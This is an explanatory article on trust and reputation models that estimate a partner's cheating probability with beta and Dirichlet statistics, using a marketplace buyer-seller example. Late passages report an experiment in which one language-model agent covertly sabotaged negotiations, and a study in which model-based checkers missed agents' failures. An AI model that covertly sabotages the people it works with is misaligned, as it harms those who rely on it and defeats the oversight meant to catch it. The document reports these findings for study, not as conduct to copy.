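# Estimating the risk of being cheated from a partner's past behaviour

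## Trust as the probability of not being cheated

In research on multi-agent systems, direct trust is an agent's estimate of how likely a partner is to behave well, based on the agent's own past dealings with that partner. A multi-agent system is any setting in which independent agents, whether programs or people, have to rely on one another to reach their goals, such as an online marketplace, a crowdsourcing platform or a file-sharing network. Agents enter and leave these systems freely and mostly look after their own interests, so an agent often has to deal with partners whose intentions it does not know.

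*Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) describes three complementary ways to protect agents from each other. Cryptography and digital signatures can establish who sent a message and that nobody tampered with it, but not the quality of what the sender provides. A central authority can forbid certain actions and punish the agents that take them. Agents can also police each other by tracking how others behave and refusing to deal with those who behave badly, and direct trust is a tool for doing this.

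### A buyer and a seller

Suppose a buyer agent wants a batch of printer parts from a seller agent in an online marketplace that requires payment in advance. Once paid, the seller can ship the parts, or it can keep the money and ship nothing. The buyer has to decide whether to pay without knowing which the seller will do.

The buyer is the trustor, the agent that must decide whether to rely on another. The seller is the trustee, the agent that can honour or exploit that reliance. These roles depend on the situation. If the seller shipped the parts before the buyer paid, the seller would be the trustor. Here, the seller cooperates if it ships the parts and defects if it keeps the money without shipping them. A defection is a trustee's failure to do what the trustor relied on it to do.

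Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or will reciprocate, even though it could gain more by defecting. A buyer would not need trust in this sense if the seller had no way of keeping the money. Their examples of defection also include selling poor-quality goods, delivering late and, on the buyer's side, failing to pay.

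"Cheating" usually implies intent, but parts can also fail to arrive because the seller is disorganised. The modeller decides whether to count inability as defection. *A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation* (Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt, 2002) cites a study of eBay auctions by Houser and Wooders, who defined a seller's reputation as the probability that he delivers the item once he has been paid. This definition treats every failure to deliver alike, as do the simplest models of direct trust. That is enough for a buyer that only wants to know whether the parts will come, but less useful to one that wants to know whether a complaint would help.

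The outcomes of a buyer's own past purchases from a seller are its direct evidence about that seller. Other buyers' reports about their own purchases are indirect evidence, which may be biased. Direct evidence avoids this problem because, as *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu, Shen et al., 2013) points out, the trustor (here, the buyer) produced the feedback itself and can be certain that it is truthful.

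### From a definition of trust to a number

According to Yu and colleagues, an intuitive way to model trust is to treat "interaction risk as the probability of being cheated". The trustor estimates this probability from the outcomes of its past interactions with the trustee. The buyer, for example, uses earlier orders to estimate the chance that the seller will keep the money on the next one. This measure of risk does not include how much the buyer would lose.

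The view of trust as a probability came into computer science from the social sciences. The sociologist Diego Gambetta set it out in 1988, in the final chapter of a collection of essays on trust. He defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent assesses that another will perform a particular action. A subjective probability is a degree of belief, so two buyers with different experiences can trust the same seller to different degrees. Gambetta also required that the trustor make the assessment before it can monitor the action (it may never be able to), and that the action affect what the trustor itself does. The buyer in the example meets both conditions, since it pays before the seller ships and would not pay if it expected nothing in return.

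In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) pointed out that Gambetta had not explained how an agent should calculate the probability, and offered a calculation that a program could carry out. He gave each trustor a trust value for each trustee, from −1 up to, but not including, +1. Negative values stand for distrust, and −1 for complete distrust. A value of 0 means that the trustor has no trust in the trustee, for instance because the two have only just met. Marsh excluded +1 because it would stand for blind trust. He did not count this as trust, since an agent that trusts blindly has stopped considering the other agent at all.

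Marsh also distinguished an agent's general trust in a partner from its situational trust, which applies to one kind of task. He would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane. He calculated situational trust as

T(y, α) = U(α) × I(α) × T̂(y)

where y is the trustee, α is the situation, U is the utility of the situation to the trustor, I is its importance to the trustor, and T̂(y) is an estimate of general trust in y. The past enters through this estimate. The trustor looks back over the trust values it held in similar situations. A "realist" takes their average, an "optimist" the highest and a "pessimist" the lowest.

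This value is only loosely a probability. Marsh describes general trust in one place as the probability that the trustor will behave "as if" it trusts the trustee, and elsewhere describes his values as subjective probabilities that the trustee will behave in a trustworthy way. Only the second description, which concerns the seller's behaviour rather than the buyer's, matches Gambetta's definition. Situational trust is even less like a probability, because a seller the buyer already trusts gets a higher value for an important order than for a trivial one, even if it is equally likely to deliver both. The multiplication also produces a positive value when the utility and the general trust are both negative. Marsh noticed this anomaly and suggested interpreting the positive value as trust that a distrusted agent will fail to carry out an unwanted task.

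Mui and colleagues objected that Marsh's range was arbitrary and that his model had problems at the extreme values and at 0. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) still uses almost the same range. In its learning algorithm, supportive outcomes raise an agent's trust value and harmful ones lower it. The algorithm limits the value to between −1 and 1, including +1, which Marsh's scale excludes.

Mui and colleagues tied the definition of trust directly to the record. For them, trust is a subjective expectation that an agent has about another's future behaviour, and the history of their encounters is the basis for it. They chose "expectation" over Gambetta's "probability" to stress that trust summarises a number of earlier encounters. In symbols, they wrote

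τ = E[θ | D]

where τ is trust, θ is the trustee's tendency to cooperate, D is the history of encounters, and E[θ | D] is the average value of θ that the trustor should expect given that history. The change of word makes no difference to the number in the simple case. When a trustee can only cooperate or defect, this expectation equals the probability, in the trustor's eyes, that the trustee will cooperate in the next encounter. What the 2002 definition adds is the source of the probability, which Gambetta had left open.

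Pinyol and Sabater-Mir report that Balke and colleagues divide trust models into two broad families. Numerical models of this kind treat trust as a subjective probability in Gambetta's sense. In cognitive models, a new experience changes the agent's wider mental state, and the intermediate steps can matter as much as the final value. Researchers in the cognitive tradition object that a probability leaves out much of what trust involves.

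### Why an agent would want a number

The most common use of a trust value is to choose between partners. Yu and colleagues describe a consensus among researchers that a trustor should always deal with the most reputable trustee it can find for the type of task, to minimise its own risk. Labels such as "trustworthy" and "very trustworthy" allow a coarser comparison than numbers do. Marsh tried a set of labels in which "high trust" covered every value from 0.75 to 0.9. A buyer that kept only the label could not tell whether a seller at 0.76 or one at 0.89 was the better choice.

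Expressing trust as a number also lets the trustor set a threshold and turn down every available partner if none reaches it. The textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations* distinguishes how much trust the trustor has in a situation from how much it needs. According to Gambetta, whom Marsh quotes, the threshold differs between people and between circumstances. A soldier who walks about in a trench in full view of the enemy needs extremely high trust that the enemy will observe an unspoken truce, because he has far more to lose by being wrong than by lying low.

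A buyer choosing between two sellers only needs a scale that ranks them correctly, but a buyer applying a threshold needs a value that means something by itself. Marsh acknowledged that his scale was weak in this respect, since one agent may regard a trust of 50% as average and another as very high. A probability removes part of the difficulty. If a buyer puts the chance of delivery at 0.5, it expects about half of such orders to arrive, and it can check this against what happens. Buyers may still disagree about whether half is good enough.

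The trustor can also use this probability to save work. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes dependence on another agent as a gamble, and argues that trust serves to reduce the work of managing it. A buyer with good reason to expect delivery can stop asking the seller for updates. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents running on language models behave similarly, checking a partner less often once it has been reliable for several games.

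### Notation and assumptions

A trustee's record is a pair of counts, (r, s), where r is the number of past interactions in which the trustee cooperated with this trustor and s is the number in which it defected. For example, a buyer that has placed ten orders with a seller and received nine of them holds the record (9, 1). *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for studying people's trust in AI systems, uses the same letters for the evidence on whether a person accepted or rejected a system's output.

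The cheating probability, d, is the probability that the trustee defects in the next interaction. The trustor never observes d and has to estimate it from the r and s it does observe. Most authors report 1 − d instead and call it the trust value. If the buyer puts d at 0.1, its trust value for the seller is 0.9. Marsh's scale needs a conversion because he matched his 0 to a probability of 0.5 on Gambetta's scale, and his negative values to probabilities below 0.5. The simplest conversion that fits is 1 − 2d, which turns a d of 0.1 into a trust of 0.8.

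Yu and colleagues observe that an agent that repairs computers reliably will not necessarily sell T-shirts reliably, so existing models usually keep a separate record for each kind of interaction. A buyer that orders both printer parts and repairs from the same seller would keep two records.

Even within one context, r and s are enough to estimate d only under certain assumptions. The simplest version of the method needs all of the following:

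- Every interaction ends in either cooperation or defection. If there are results in between, such as parts that arrive two days late, the estimate depends on where the trustor draws the line.
- The trustor sees the outcome at once. If a fault only shows after some months, the record counts a defection as a cooperation until then, and the seller looks safer than it is.
- The trustor records the outcome correctly. If it blames the seller for parcels that the courier lost, its estimate of d comes out too high.
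- The trustee keeps one identity. If a seller can come back under a new name, it sheds its past defections and starts again at (0, 0).
- The trustee's probability of defecting is fixed. If it changes, old outcomes are a poor guide to the next one, and a seller can build up a good record in order to exploit it later.
- Interactions are independent, so that one outcome has no influence on the next. If defections come in runs, ten outcomes carry less information than the trustor thinks, and it becomes too sure of its estimate.

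Researchers hold some of these assumptions more firmly than others. Yu and colleagues list as fundamental to the field the assumption that a trustee can be recognised by at least one identity. They class the assumptions that outcomes are binary and that the effect is known immediately as simplifications that only some models need. Ramchurn and colleagues use a scale from complete defection to complete cooperation, on which a slight delay would count as poor cooperation. Another model in the 2013 survey rates a trustee separately on whether it produces a result, keeps to the budget, meets the deadline and reaches the expected quality.

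The assumption about identity is easy to break in an open system. Ramchurn and colleagues describe an agent that sells low-quality products, leaves as soon as it gets paid and rejoins without penalty. Mui and colleagues cite Friedman and Resnick, who showed that easily changed names create an incentive to misbehave. A record is therefore most useful where a new identity is hard to get or the seller has a reason to keep its old one.

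Independence is also doubtful because partners who meet repeatedly react to each other. Mui and colleagues assume independence in their calculations but concede in a footnote that it is unrealistic for repeated interactions between two agents. A seller might follow tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other side's last move. Its defections would then depend on the buyer's conduct, so d would no longer describe the seller alone. Mui and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming that the trustor always cooperates. A tit-for-tat seller would never defect against such a buyer, but it might defect many times against one that sometimes withheld payment.

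## Turning a record of outcomes into a probability

A trustor that holds a record (r, s) for a partner can turn it into a cheating probability with a short formula:

d = (s + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, which revises an initial belief about an unknown quantity with each new piece of evidence. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) used the formula to build a reputation system for online markets, and Mui and colleagues independently derived the same calculation. The beta reputation system pools feedback from many users, but the arithmetic is the same for a single buyer that counts only its own orders.

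### The calculation step by step

After each order, the buyer goes through four steps:

1. It labels the outcome as a cooperation or a defection.
2. It adds 1 to r for a cooperation, or 1 to s for a defection.
3. It updates its beta distribution to Beta(r + 1, s + 1). A beta distribution is a curve over the possible values of a probability, and two numbers fix its shape. Here the curve runs over the possible values of 1 − d, the seller's probability of cooperating. The first number goes with cooperations and the second with defections.
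4. It takes the average of the curve, (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), and subtracts it from 1 to get d.

The buyer can calculate d from the counts without drawing the curve, but the width of the curve shows how certain the estimate is.

Before the first order, the record is (0, 0) and d is 0.5. One delivery lowers d to 0.33, and a second lowers it to 0.25. If the seller keeps the money on the third order, d rises to 0.4. The sequence of outcomes doesn't matter, so a seller that defected first and then delivered twice would also have a d of 0.4.

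Jøsang and Ismail give the example of a record with seven cooperations and one defection. The curve is Beta(8, 2), its average is 0.8, and d is 2/10, or 0.2. The raw frequency of defection is only 1/8, or 0.125. For display to users, they also convert the result to a rating between −1 and 1, here 0.6, using the same 1 − 2d conversion that fits probabilities to Marsh's scale.

### Where the formula comes from

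Suppose a market has only two kinds of seller. Careful sellers defect on 10% of orders and careless sellers on 50%, and the buyer initially considers a new seller equally likely to be either. It places eight orders with one seller, receives seven and loses one. The probability of that sequence is 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.048, if the seller is careful, and 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, if the seller is careless. The sequence is about twelve times as likely from a careful seller, so the buyer should now be about 92% sure that the seller is careful. The probability of being cheated on the next order is the average of the two defection rates, weighted by the probability of each kind of seller, which is 0.92 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.5, or about 0.13.

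The full calculation does the same with every rate between 0 and 1. Let x stand for a possible value of the cheating probability. If x never changes and the outcomes are independent, the probability of a particular sequence of r cooperations and s defections is

likelihood(x) = xˢ (1 − x)ʳ

The prior is the weight that the buyer gave to each value of x before the first order. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior, the weight that each value should have now:

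posterior(x) ∝ prior(x) × xˢ (1 − x)ʳ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A uniform prior gives every x the same weight, so the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood, which is that of a beta distribution. The probability that the seller defects next time is the average of x under the posterior:

d = ∫ x · xˢ (1 − x)ʳ dx / ∫ xˢ (1 − x)ʳ dx

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For whole numbers, the lower integral equals s! r! / (r + s + 1)!, and the upper one equals (s + 1)! r! / (r + s + 2)!. Dividing the upper by the lower leaves (s + 1) / (r + s + 2).

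If the buyer starts from any other beta distribution, Beta(a, b), the posterior is also a beta distribution, Beta(a + r, b + s). Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. The buyer therefore only has to keep two running totals, rather than store and recalculate a whole curve. Krukow, Nielsen and Sassone give the full derivation in *Probabilistic Computational Trust*, and note that the papers that introduced beta-based systems give less detail. They add that some of these systems depart from the model, for instance by using a forgetting factor to give old outcomes less weight.

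The derivation also explains the gap between 0.2 and 0.125 in the example. The average value of the probability of cooperation is 0.8, although Jøsang and Ismail describe this as the most likely value. The most likely value is 7/8, the raw frequency, where the curve peaks. The average is lower because, after only eight orders, the seller's true probability of cooperating could be well below 7/8 but cannot be far above it, since it cannot exceed 1.

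### Raw frequency or a prior

Some systems use no prior. Krukow and colleagues describe a peer-to-peer system by Despotovic and Aberer that estimates the probability of cheating as the raw frequency, s / (r + s). *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a similar score for agents that run on language models. Each agent starts at 0.5, and after its first answer, its score is the share of its answers that proved correct. One correct answer raises the score to 1. For high-stakes decisions, the system uses a more cautious figure that allows for small samples.

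Raw frequency works poorly for short records. A buyer whose only order from a seller arrived would estimate the risk of being cheated at zero, and would have no reason to limit the size of its next order. Krukow and colleagues measured this error using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average number of bits a trustor loses by relying on its estimate instead of the true probability. The divergence is infinite if the trustor gives zero probability to something that can happen. On this measure, the uniform prior does better than raw frequency for every seller except those that always cheat or always deliver, for which raw frequency does better.

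This conclusion depends heavily on the infinite penalty. Raw frequency does better for reliable sellers under a milder measure, root-mean-square error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. If a seller defects on 5% of orders, the typical error from a ten-order record is about 0.07 with raw frequency and about 0.09 with the uniform prior. The uniform prior makes reliable sellers look worse than they are, so the buyer misses some good deals, but raw frequency can make a risky seller look perfectly safe.

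Nielsen, Krukow and Sassone, in *A Bayesian model for event-based trust*, place both rules in one family:

d = (s + ε) / (r + s + 2ε)

Setting ε to 0 gives raw frequency and setting it to 1 gives the uniform prior. They derive the best ε for a partner whose true cheating probability is d:

ε = 2d(1 − d) / (1 − 2d)²

By this formula, the uniform prior is the best choice only for partners that cheat about 21% or 79% of the time. For a partner that cheats 5% of the time, the best ε is about 0.12. Nielsen and colleagues state the result for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and for records of any length, but one step of the proof multiplies each term of a sum by a different factor, and the result fails for records of three outcomes. The formula is exact for squared error, whatever the length of the record. A trustor cannot apply the formula directly, because they would already need to know d, but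 it shows that the uniform prior is a poor fit for a market in which most sellers are honest.

### How much the prior matters

With a general prior Beta(a, b), the estimate becomes

d = (s + b) / (r + s + a + b)

The two numbers work like imaginary past orders. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), adds one delivery and one defection to the record. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which statisticians often use when they know little in advance, adds half a delivery and half a defection. A buyer that expects sellers to deliver nine times out of ten might start from Beta(9, 1), which adds nine deliveries and one defection.

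| Record (r, s) | Raw frequency | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior | Beta(9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | undefined | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| (2, 0) | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| (7, 1) | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| (90, 10) | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

After two deliveries, the estimate under the uniform prior is three times the estimate under Beta(9, 1). A buyer that refuses any seller with a d above 0.2 would reject this seller under the uniform prior but accept it under either of the others, on the same evidence. After 100 orders, all three estimates lie between 0.10 and 0.11.

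The prior matters less as real orders accumulate because its number of imaginary orders is fixed. The uniform prior supplies half of the combined total after two real orders and about 2% after 100. Beta(9, 1) loses influence more slowly and still supplies 9% after 100 real orders. Its estimate agrees with the others in the last row partly because the seller happened to defect at the rate this prior predicted. If the seller had defected on 50 of the 100 orders, the uniform prior would give 0.50 and Beta(9, 1) would give 0.46.

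Mui and colleagues use the uniform prior for "complete strangers", agents with no previous encounters and no acquaintances in common. They describe it as an assumption of ignorance, but a buyer who uses it still predicts that a stranger is as likely to keep the money as to ship the parts. That would be far too pessimistic in most real markets, and a trustor can do better by learning its prior from similar partners.

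### Partial and weighted outcomes

When parts arrive late, Jøsang and Ismail let the buyer count the order as partly a cooperation and partly a defection, splitting the outcome between r and s. A half-satisfactory order adds 0.5 to each, so it still counts as one outcome in total.

Since many users would find it confusing to enter two numbers, they also offer a version with a single rating v, from −1 for complete dissatisfaction to 1 for complete satisfaction. A weight w sets how much the outcome counts, and the system adds

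w(1 + v) / 2 to r and w(1 − v) / 2 to s

A late delivery that the buyer rates at 0.5 with a weight of 1 adds 0.75 to r and 0.25 to s. If the record was (7, 1) before, it becomes (7.75, 1.25), and d rises from 0.2 to about 0.205.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) used split outcomes in an experiment with language-model agents that negotiated with the same partners over 20 games. After each game, every agent counted its positive and negative observations about each of the others. The program then turned the counts into shares, so three positive observations and one negative one added 0.75 positive and 0.25 negative. A long game with many observations therefore counted no more than a short one.

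Jøsang and Ismail suggest that the weight w can also reflect the value of the transaction, so that a seller's rating does not depend too much on trivial sales. Suppose a seller delivers 20 cables at $1 each, then takes $200 for a printer and never sends it. With equal weights, the record is (20, 1) and d is 0.09. If each $10 counts as one outcome, the record becomes (2, 20) and d rises to 0.88.

Neither extension follows from the derivation above. Jøsang and Ismail acknowledge that combining feedback is not the same as observing a process with two outcomes, and a seller that either cooperates or defects cannot produce three quarters of a cooperation. With split outcomes, d is closer to an expected share of dissatisfaction than to a probability of being cheated, and with value weights it is closer to the share of the buyer's money for which the seller fails to deliver. The value-weighted result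 also depends on the unit. If each $100 counted as one outcome instead of each $10, the printer seller's d would be 0.71, because the prior would have more influence when the total weight is smaller. Giving one lost printer a weight of 20 also counts it as 20 independent defections, which makes the buyer far too sure of its estimate.

### Several rating levels

Splitting outcomes also discards information. If a buyer records every average order as half a cooperation and half a defection, a seller with ten average orders has the record (5, 5). A seller with five excellent orders and five terrible ones has the same record, although the buyer may see the two sellers very differently.

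Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, solve this by keeping a separate count for each rating level. They replace the beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, which extends it to more than two outcomes. The probability that the next outcome falls at level i is

S(i) = (R(i) + C · a(i)) / (C + total number of ratings)

where R(i) is the number of past ratings at level i, a(i) is the probability of that level before any evidence, and C is the weight of the prior. With two levels, equal starting probabilities and C = 2, this is the beta formula again.

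Jøsang and Haller compare two sellers rated on a five-level scale. One has ten ratings at the middle level, and the other has five at the lowest and five at the highest. The probability that the next rating will be the lowest is 0.03 for the first seller and 0.45 for the second. A buyer that regards only the lowest level as cheating can read d directly from these figures. A single score between 0 and 1 would hide the difference between the sellers, because both would get 0.5.

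The total weight of the prior, C, needs more care when the rating scale has many levels. A uniform prior adds one imaginary rating to each level, so it adds 100 on a scale with 100 levels. Jøsang and Haller point out that if 100 real ratings then all fell at the same level, the system would give that level a probability of only about one half. They therefore recommend keeping C at 2 however many levels there are, which raises the probability in this case to 0.98. With more than two levels, however, the resulting prior is not uniform.

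Nielsen and colleagues extend the Dirichlet approach to exchanges with several stages. They treat an exchange as a series of choices by the partner, and use the partner's past choices to estimate how likely each option is at each stage. A buyer could then estimate, for example, the chance that a seller will confirm an order but fail to ship it.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

A seller can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. *Task Delegation using Experience-Based Multi-Dimensional Trust* (Griffiths, 2005) therefore gives each partner four trust values between 0 and 1, for completing the task, keeping to the expected cost, finishing on time and delivering the expected quality. After each task, the trustor raises the values for the expectations the partner met and lowers the values for those it didn't.

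Griffiths uses an update rule instead of the beta formula. When a partner meets an expectation, its trust value T rises by ω × T × (1 − T), where ω is a weight that the designer chooses. When it fails, T falls by an amount of the same form. The starting value serves as the prior, and is high for an "optimist" and low for a "pessimist". The results are not probabilities, and Griffiths says that the numbers have no strong meaning in themselves. The rule also changes T very little when T is near 0 or 1. With ω at 0.5, one failure lowers a trust value of 0.5 by about 0.13, but lowers a value of 0.95 by only about 0.02, even if that high value comes from an optimistic start rather than experience. The beta formula avoids this problem because the size of each step depends on how many outcomes the trustor has seen. A designer could keep Griffiths's four dimensions and store a record (r, s) for each.

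To choose a partner, the trustor raises each trust value, and the advertised cost and quality, to a power that reflects its importance, then multiplies the results. The trustor can change these powers when its priorities change, without collecting new evidence. In a worked example, one partner is strong on completing tasks (0.93) but weak on quality (0.42). The second is weak on completion (0.42) but strong on cost (0.95) and quality (0.71). When the powers are nearly equal, with a slightly higher one for completion, the first partner wins by 6.74 to 5.41. When the trustor cares mainly about cost and quality, the second wins by 6.12 to 5.97.

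Griffiths tested the method in a simulation with 30 agents. The four values led to no fewer failures than a single overall trust value when the trustor compared trust values on a scale with more than ten steps. However, the quality of the completed work was about 30% higher than with the other methods once the scale had more than about 20 steps, though each completed task cost more.

### Separate records for separate contexts

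Keeping a separate record for each kind of task makes each record shorter, whereas keeping several scores does not, because every order updates all of them. Suppose a seller has delivered eight orders of printer parts without a failure and has completed three of four repairs. One combined record would be (11, 1), with a d of 0.14. Separate records give 0.10 for parts and 0.33 for repairs. The separate figures are more relevant to the next order, but the repair figure depends heavily on the prior because it rests on only four outcomes. It would be 0.30 under Jeffreys' prior and 0.14 under Beta(9, 1).

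*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* applies the separation strictly. An agent that has earned trust in coding starts again at 0.5 when it first answers a medical question, and the system never uses an average across fields. This rule is meant to stop an agent with a strong reputation in one field from overruling a specialist in another. It also limits how much influence an attacker can gain through a single compromised agent. However, the system ignores evidence that could be useful, since an agent that is careless in one field may well be careless in another.

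Mui and colleagues left open how to apply an estimate from one context to another. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues review later attempts in *Reputation assessment*. One system, POYRAZ, uses a formal description of how contexts relate to count only the interactions relevant to the present context. Taylor and colleagues suggest instead weighting each interaction by how similar its context is to the present one. If the buyer in the example counted each order of parts as half a repair, its record for repairs would be (7, 1) and d would be 0.2. The buyer would still have to decide how similar parts and repairs are, and the estimate depends directly on that decision.

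### Errors in labelling outcomes

All of these calculations assume that the labels are correct. Suppose a seller defects on 5% of orders and the buyer notices every defection. The buyer also wrongly records a defection for 10% of the orders that did arrive, perhaps because its own mail room mislays parcels. The recorded rate of defection will be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. A longer record will make the buyer more confident in its estimate without correcting the error. After 1,000 orders the buyer will have recorded about 145 defections, and its d will be close to 0.146, almost three times the true rate.

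In general, if the buyer records a fraction q of the true defections and wrongly accuses the seller in a fraction f of the cooperations, the recorded rate p is

p = q · d + f · (1 − d)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same relationship for language models that grade the work of other systems, where the grader's mistakes distort the measured success rate. False accusations distort the recorded rate most when real defections are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for rare violations of content rules. If 10% of honest trades are wrongly recorded as cheating, a seller who cheats 5% of the time has a recorded rate of 14.5%, while one who cheats half the time has a recorded rate of 55%. Missing one defection in ten would lower the first seller's recorded rate only to 4.5%.

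The buyer will still tend to rank sellers correctly if the errors are equally common for all of them and it records a defection more often when one has happened than when none has. A buyer with a fixed threshold would fare worse, because if it refused all sellers with an estimated risk above 10%, it would turn away the 5% seller for good.

A buyer that knows its error rates can undo the bias by solving the equation for d:

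d = (p − f) / (q − f)

In the example this gives (0.145 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), which is 0.05. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator. To find the error rates, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares the LLM judge's labels with human labels on a sample of cases. A buyer could do the same by tracing a sample of its orders, but the sample has to resemble the rest. If the buyer traced only expensive orders, which it handles with more care, it would underestimate its errors on cheap ones.

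The correction works poorly for short records. If the buyer has recorded one defection in 20 orders, the formula gives (0.05 − 0.10) / 0.90, a negative probability. The correction also becomes unstable when the labels are barely better than guesses, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If the buyer records 30% of true defections and makes false accusations in 20% of other cases, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes ten points in d.

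When checks miss every defection, the record contains no failures from which to estimate the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined language models that check the work of agents handling transactions. For one batch of conversations, the checker reported no failures. According to the study, such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people independently check some of the cases. A buyer that never inspects its parts would have the same problem, because its records would show no defections by any seller.

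The negotiation experiment by Sarker and colleagues shows a milder case. In each game, one of the five participants secretly wanted the talks to fail. Under the other agents' written rules for labelling behaviour, a participant was marked down for breaking a commitment or for rejecting a deal on grounds that contradicted an earlier endorsement, but not for a firm refusal alone. The agents reported far less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about the honest participants. The saboteur's trust value stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to its starting value of 0.5 and so much like a stranger's, while the honest participants' values rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The agents still ranked the saboteur last in about nine out of ten assessments, so their records were good enough to identify the worst partner.

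## How much a record can establish

A buyer that received one of its two orders from a seller puts the cheating probability, d, at 0.5, and so does a buyer that received 100 of 200. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011) point out in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* that a single probability cannot distinguish the two cases, although the second buyer has far more reason to rely on its estimate. One more defection would raise the first buyer's d to 0.6 and leave the second's at about 0.5.

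Many trust models therefore keep a second number beside d to express how firm the estimate is, but they differ in what that number measures.

### Confidence within a chosen margin

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, present TRAVOS, a trust model for software agents that form temporary partnerships. The trustor first chooses a margin of error, ε. It then calculates its confidence, γ, which is the probability that the true value lies within ε of its estimate:

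γ = ∫ xˢ (1 − x)ʳ dx / ∫ xˢ (1 − x)ʳ dx

The formula gives the share of the area under the posterior curve that lies within ε of its average, d. The integral in the numerator runs from d − ε to d + ε, and the one in the denominator runs from 0 to 1. The variable x is a possible value of the cheating probability.

Teacy and colleagues give the example of a record of four cooperations and three defections, which produces the curve Beta(5, 4). With ε at 0.1, they report a confidence of 0.4 (0.45 to two decimal places). The buyer estimates d at 0.44, so the true value is slightly more likely than not to lie outside the range from 0.34 to 0.54. In their second example, the curve Beta(19, 20) pools the reports of three agents and has a confidence of 0.8.

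With the same margin, the two buyers from the start of the section have confidences of 0.30 (the buyer with two orders) and 0.996 (the buyer with 200). If a TRAVOS agent's confidence falls below a minimum it set in advance, it treats its own experience as insufficient and asks other agents for their opinions.

The confidence depends on the margin ε as well as the record. Widening ε from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the confidence for the record (4, 3) from 0.45 to 0.78. A margin of 0.1 is fairly narrow around a d of 0.5, but around a d of 0.05 it covers everything from a seller that never cheats to one that cheats on 15% of orders.

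### Certainty as distance from ignorance

Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust* (2010), avoid the choice of a margin by measuring how far the record has moved the trustor from complete ignorance. With no record and a uniform prior, the trustor's curve is a flat line at height 1. Each outcome pushes the curve above that line in some places and below it in others. Certainty is half the area between the curve and the line:

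c(r, s) = ½ ∫ |f(x) − 1| dx

where f is the posterior curve and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Without the factor of one half, the formula would count every shift twice, because the area that the curve gains above the line always equals the area it loses below.

If a buyer knows only that d lies within a certain range, its certainty is the share of the scale it has ruled out. For example, if it knew only that d was below 0.5, its curve would be flat at height 2 over half of the scale, and its certainty would be 0.5. If it knew only that d was between 0.4 and 0.5, its certainty would be 0.9.

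For one cooperation and one defection, the posterior curve is 6x(1 − x), which lies above 1 when x is between 0.21 and 0.79. The area between the curve and the line at 1 over that range is 0.19. For two cooperations, the curve is 3(1 − x)², which lies above 1 when x is below 0.42, and the corresponding area is 0.38. By this measure, two cooperations give the buyer twice as much certainty as one cooperation and one defection.

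Wang and Singh proved that certainty rises with the number of outcomes if the share of defections stays the same, and falls as the evidence becomes more mixed if the number of outcomes stays the same. Their formula gives a certainty of 0.45 for the record (5, 5) and 0.76 for (50, 50), although Wang and Singh print 0.46 and 0.70. With four outcomes, they give a certainty of 0.54 when all four agree, 0.35 when they split three to one, and 0.29 when they split evenly.

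More evidence can reduce certainty. If a seller has delivered all ten of a buyer's orders, the buyer's certainty is 0.72. It falls to 0.62 if the seller defects on the eleventh order, and after ten deliveries and ten defections it is 0.56. Wang and Singh consider this realistic, since conflicting evidence can shake an agent's beliefs.

### Uncertainty in subjective logic

Subjective logic, a system that Audun Jøsang developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence, takes a different view of mixed records. It describes an agent's opinion with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) gives the standard conversion from a record:

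belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A record of (1, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.5, while a record of (100, 100) has an uncertainty of about 0.01. Uncertainty depends only on the total number of outcomes, so (10, 0) and (5, 5) both have an uncertainty of 0.17.

The formula has a simple connection to the prior: uncertainty is the share of the uniform prior's two imaginary orders in the combined total. If u stands for uncertainty, the cheating probability for any record with at least one outcome is

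d = (1 − u) × s / (r + s) + u × 0.5

The trustor's estimate is a weighted average of the raw frequency and the prior value of 0.5, and the uncertainty u is the weight on the prior. When u is 0.17, about a sixth of the buyer's estimate comes from the prior and the rest from the seller's conduct.

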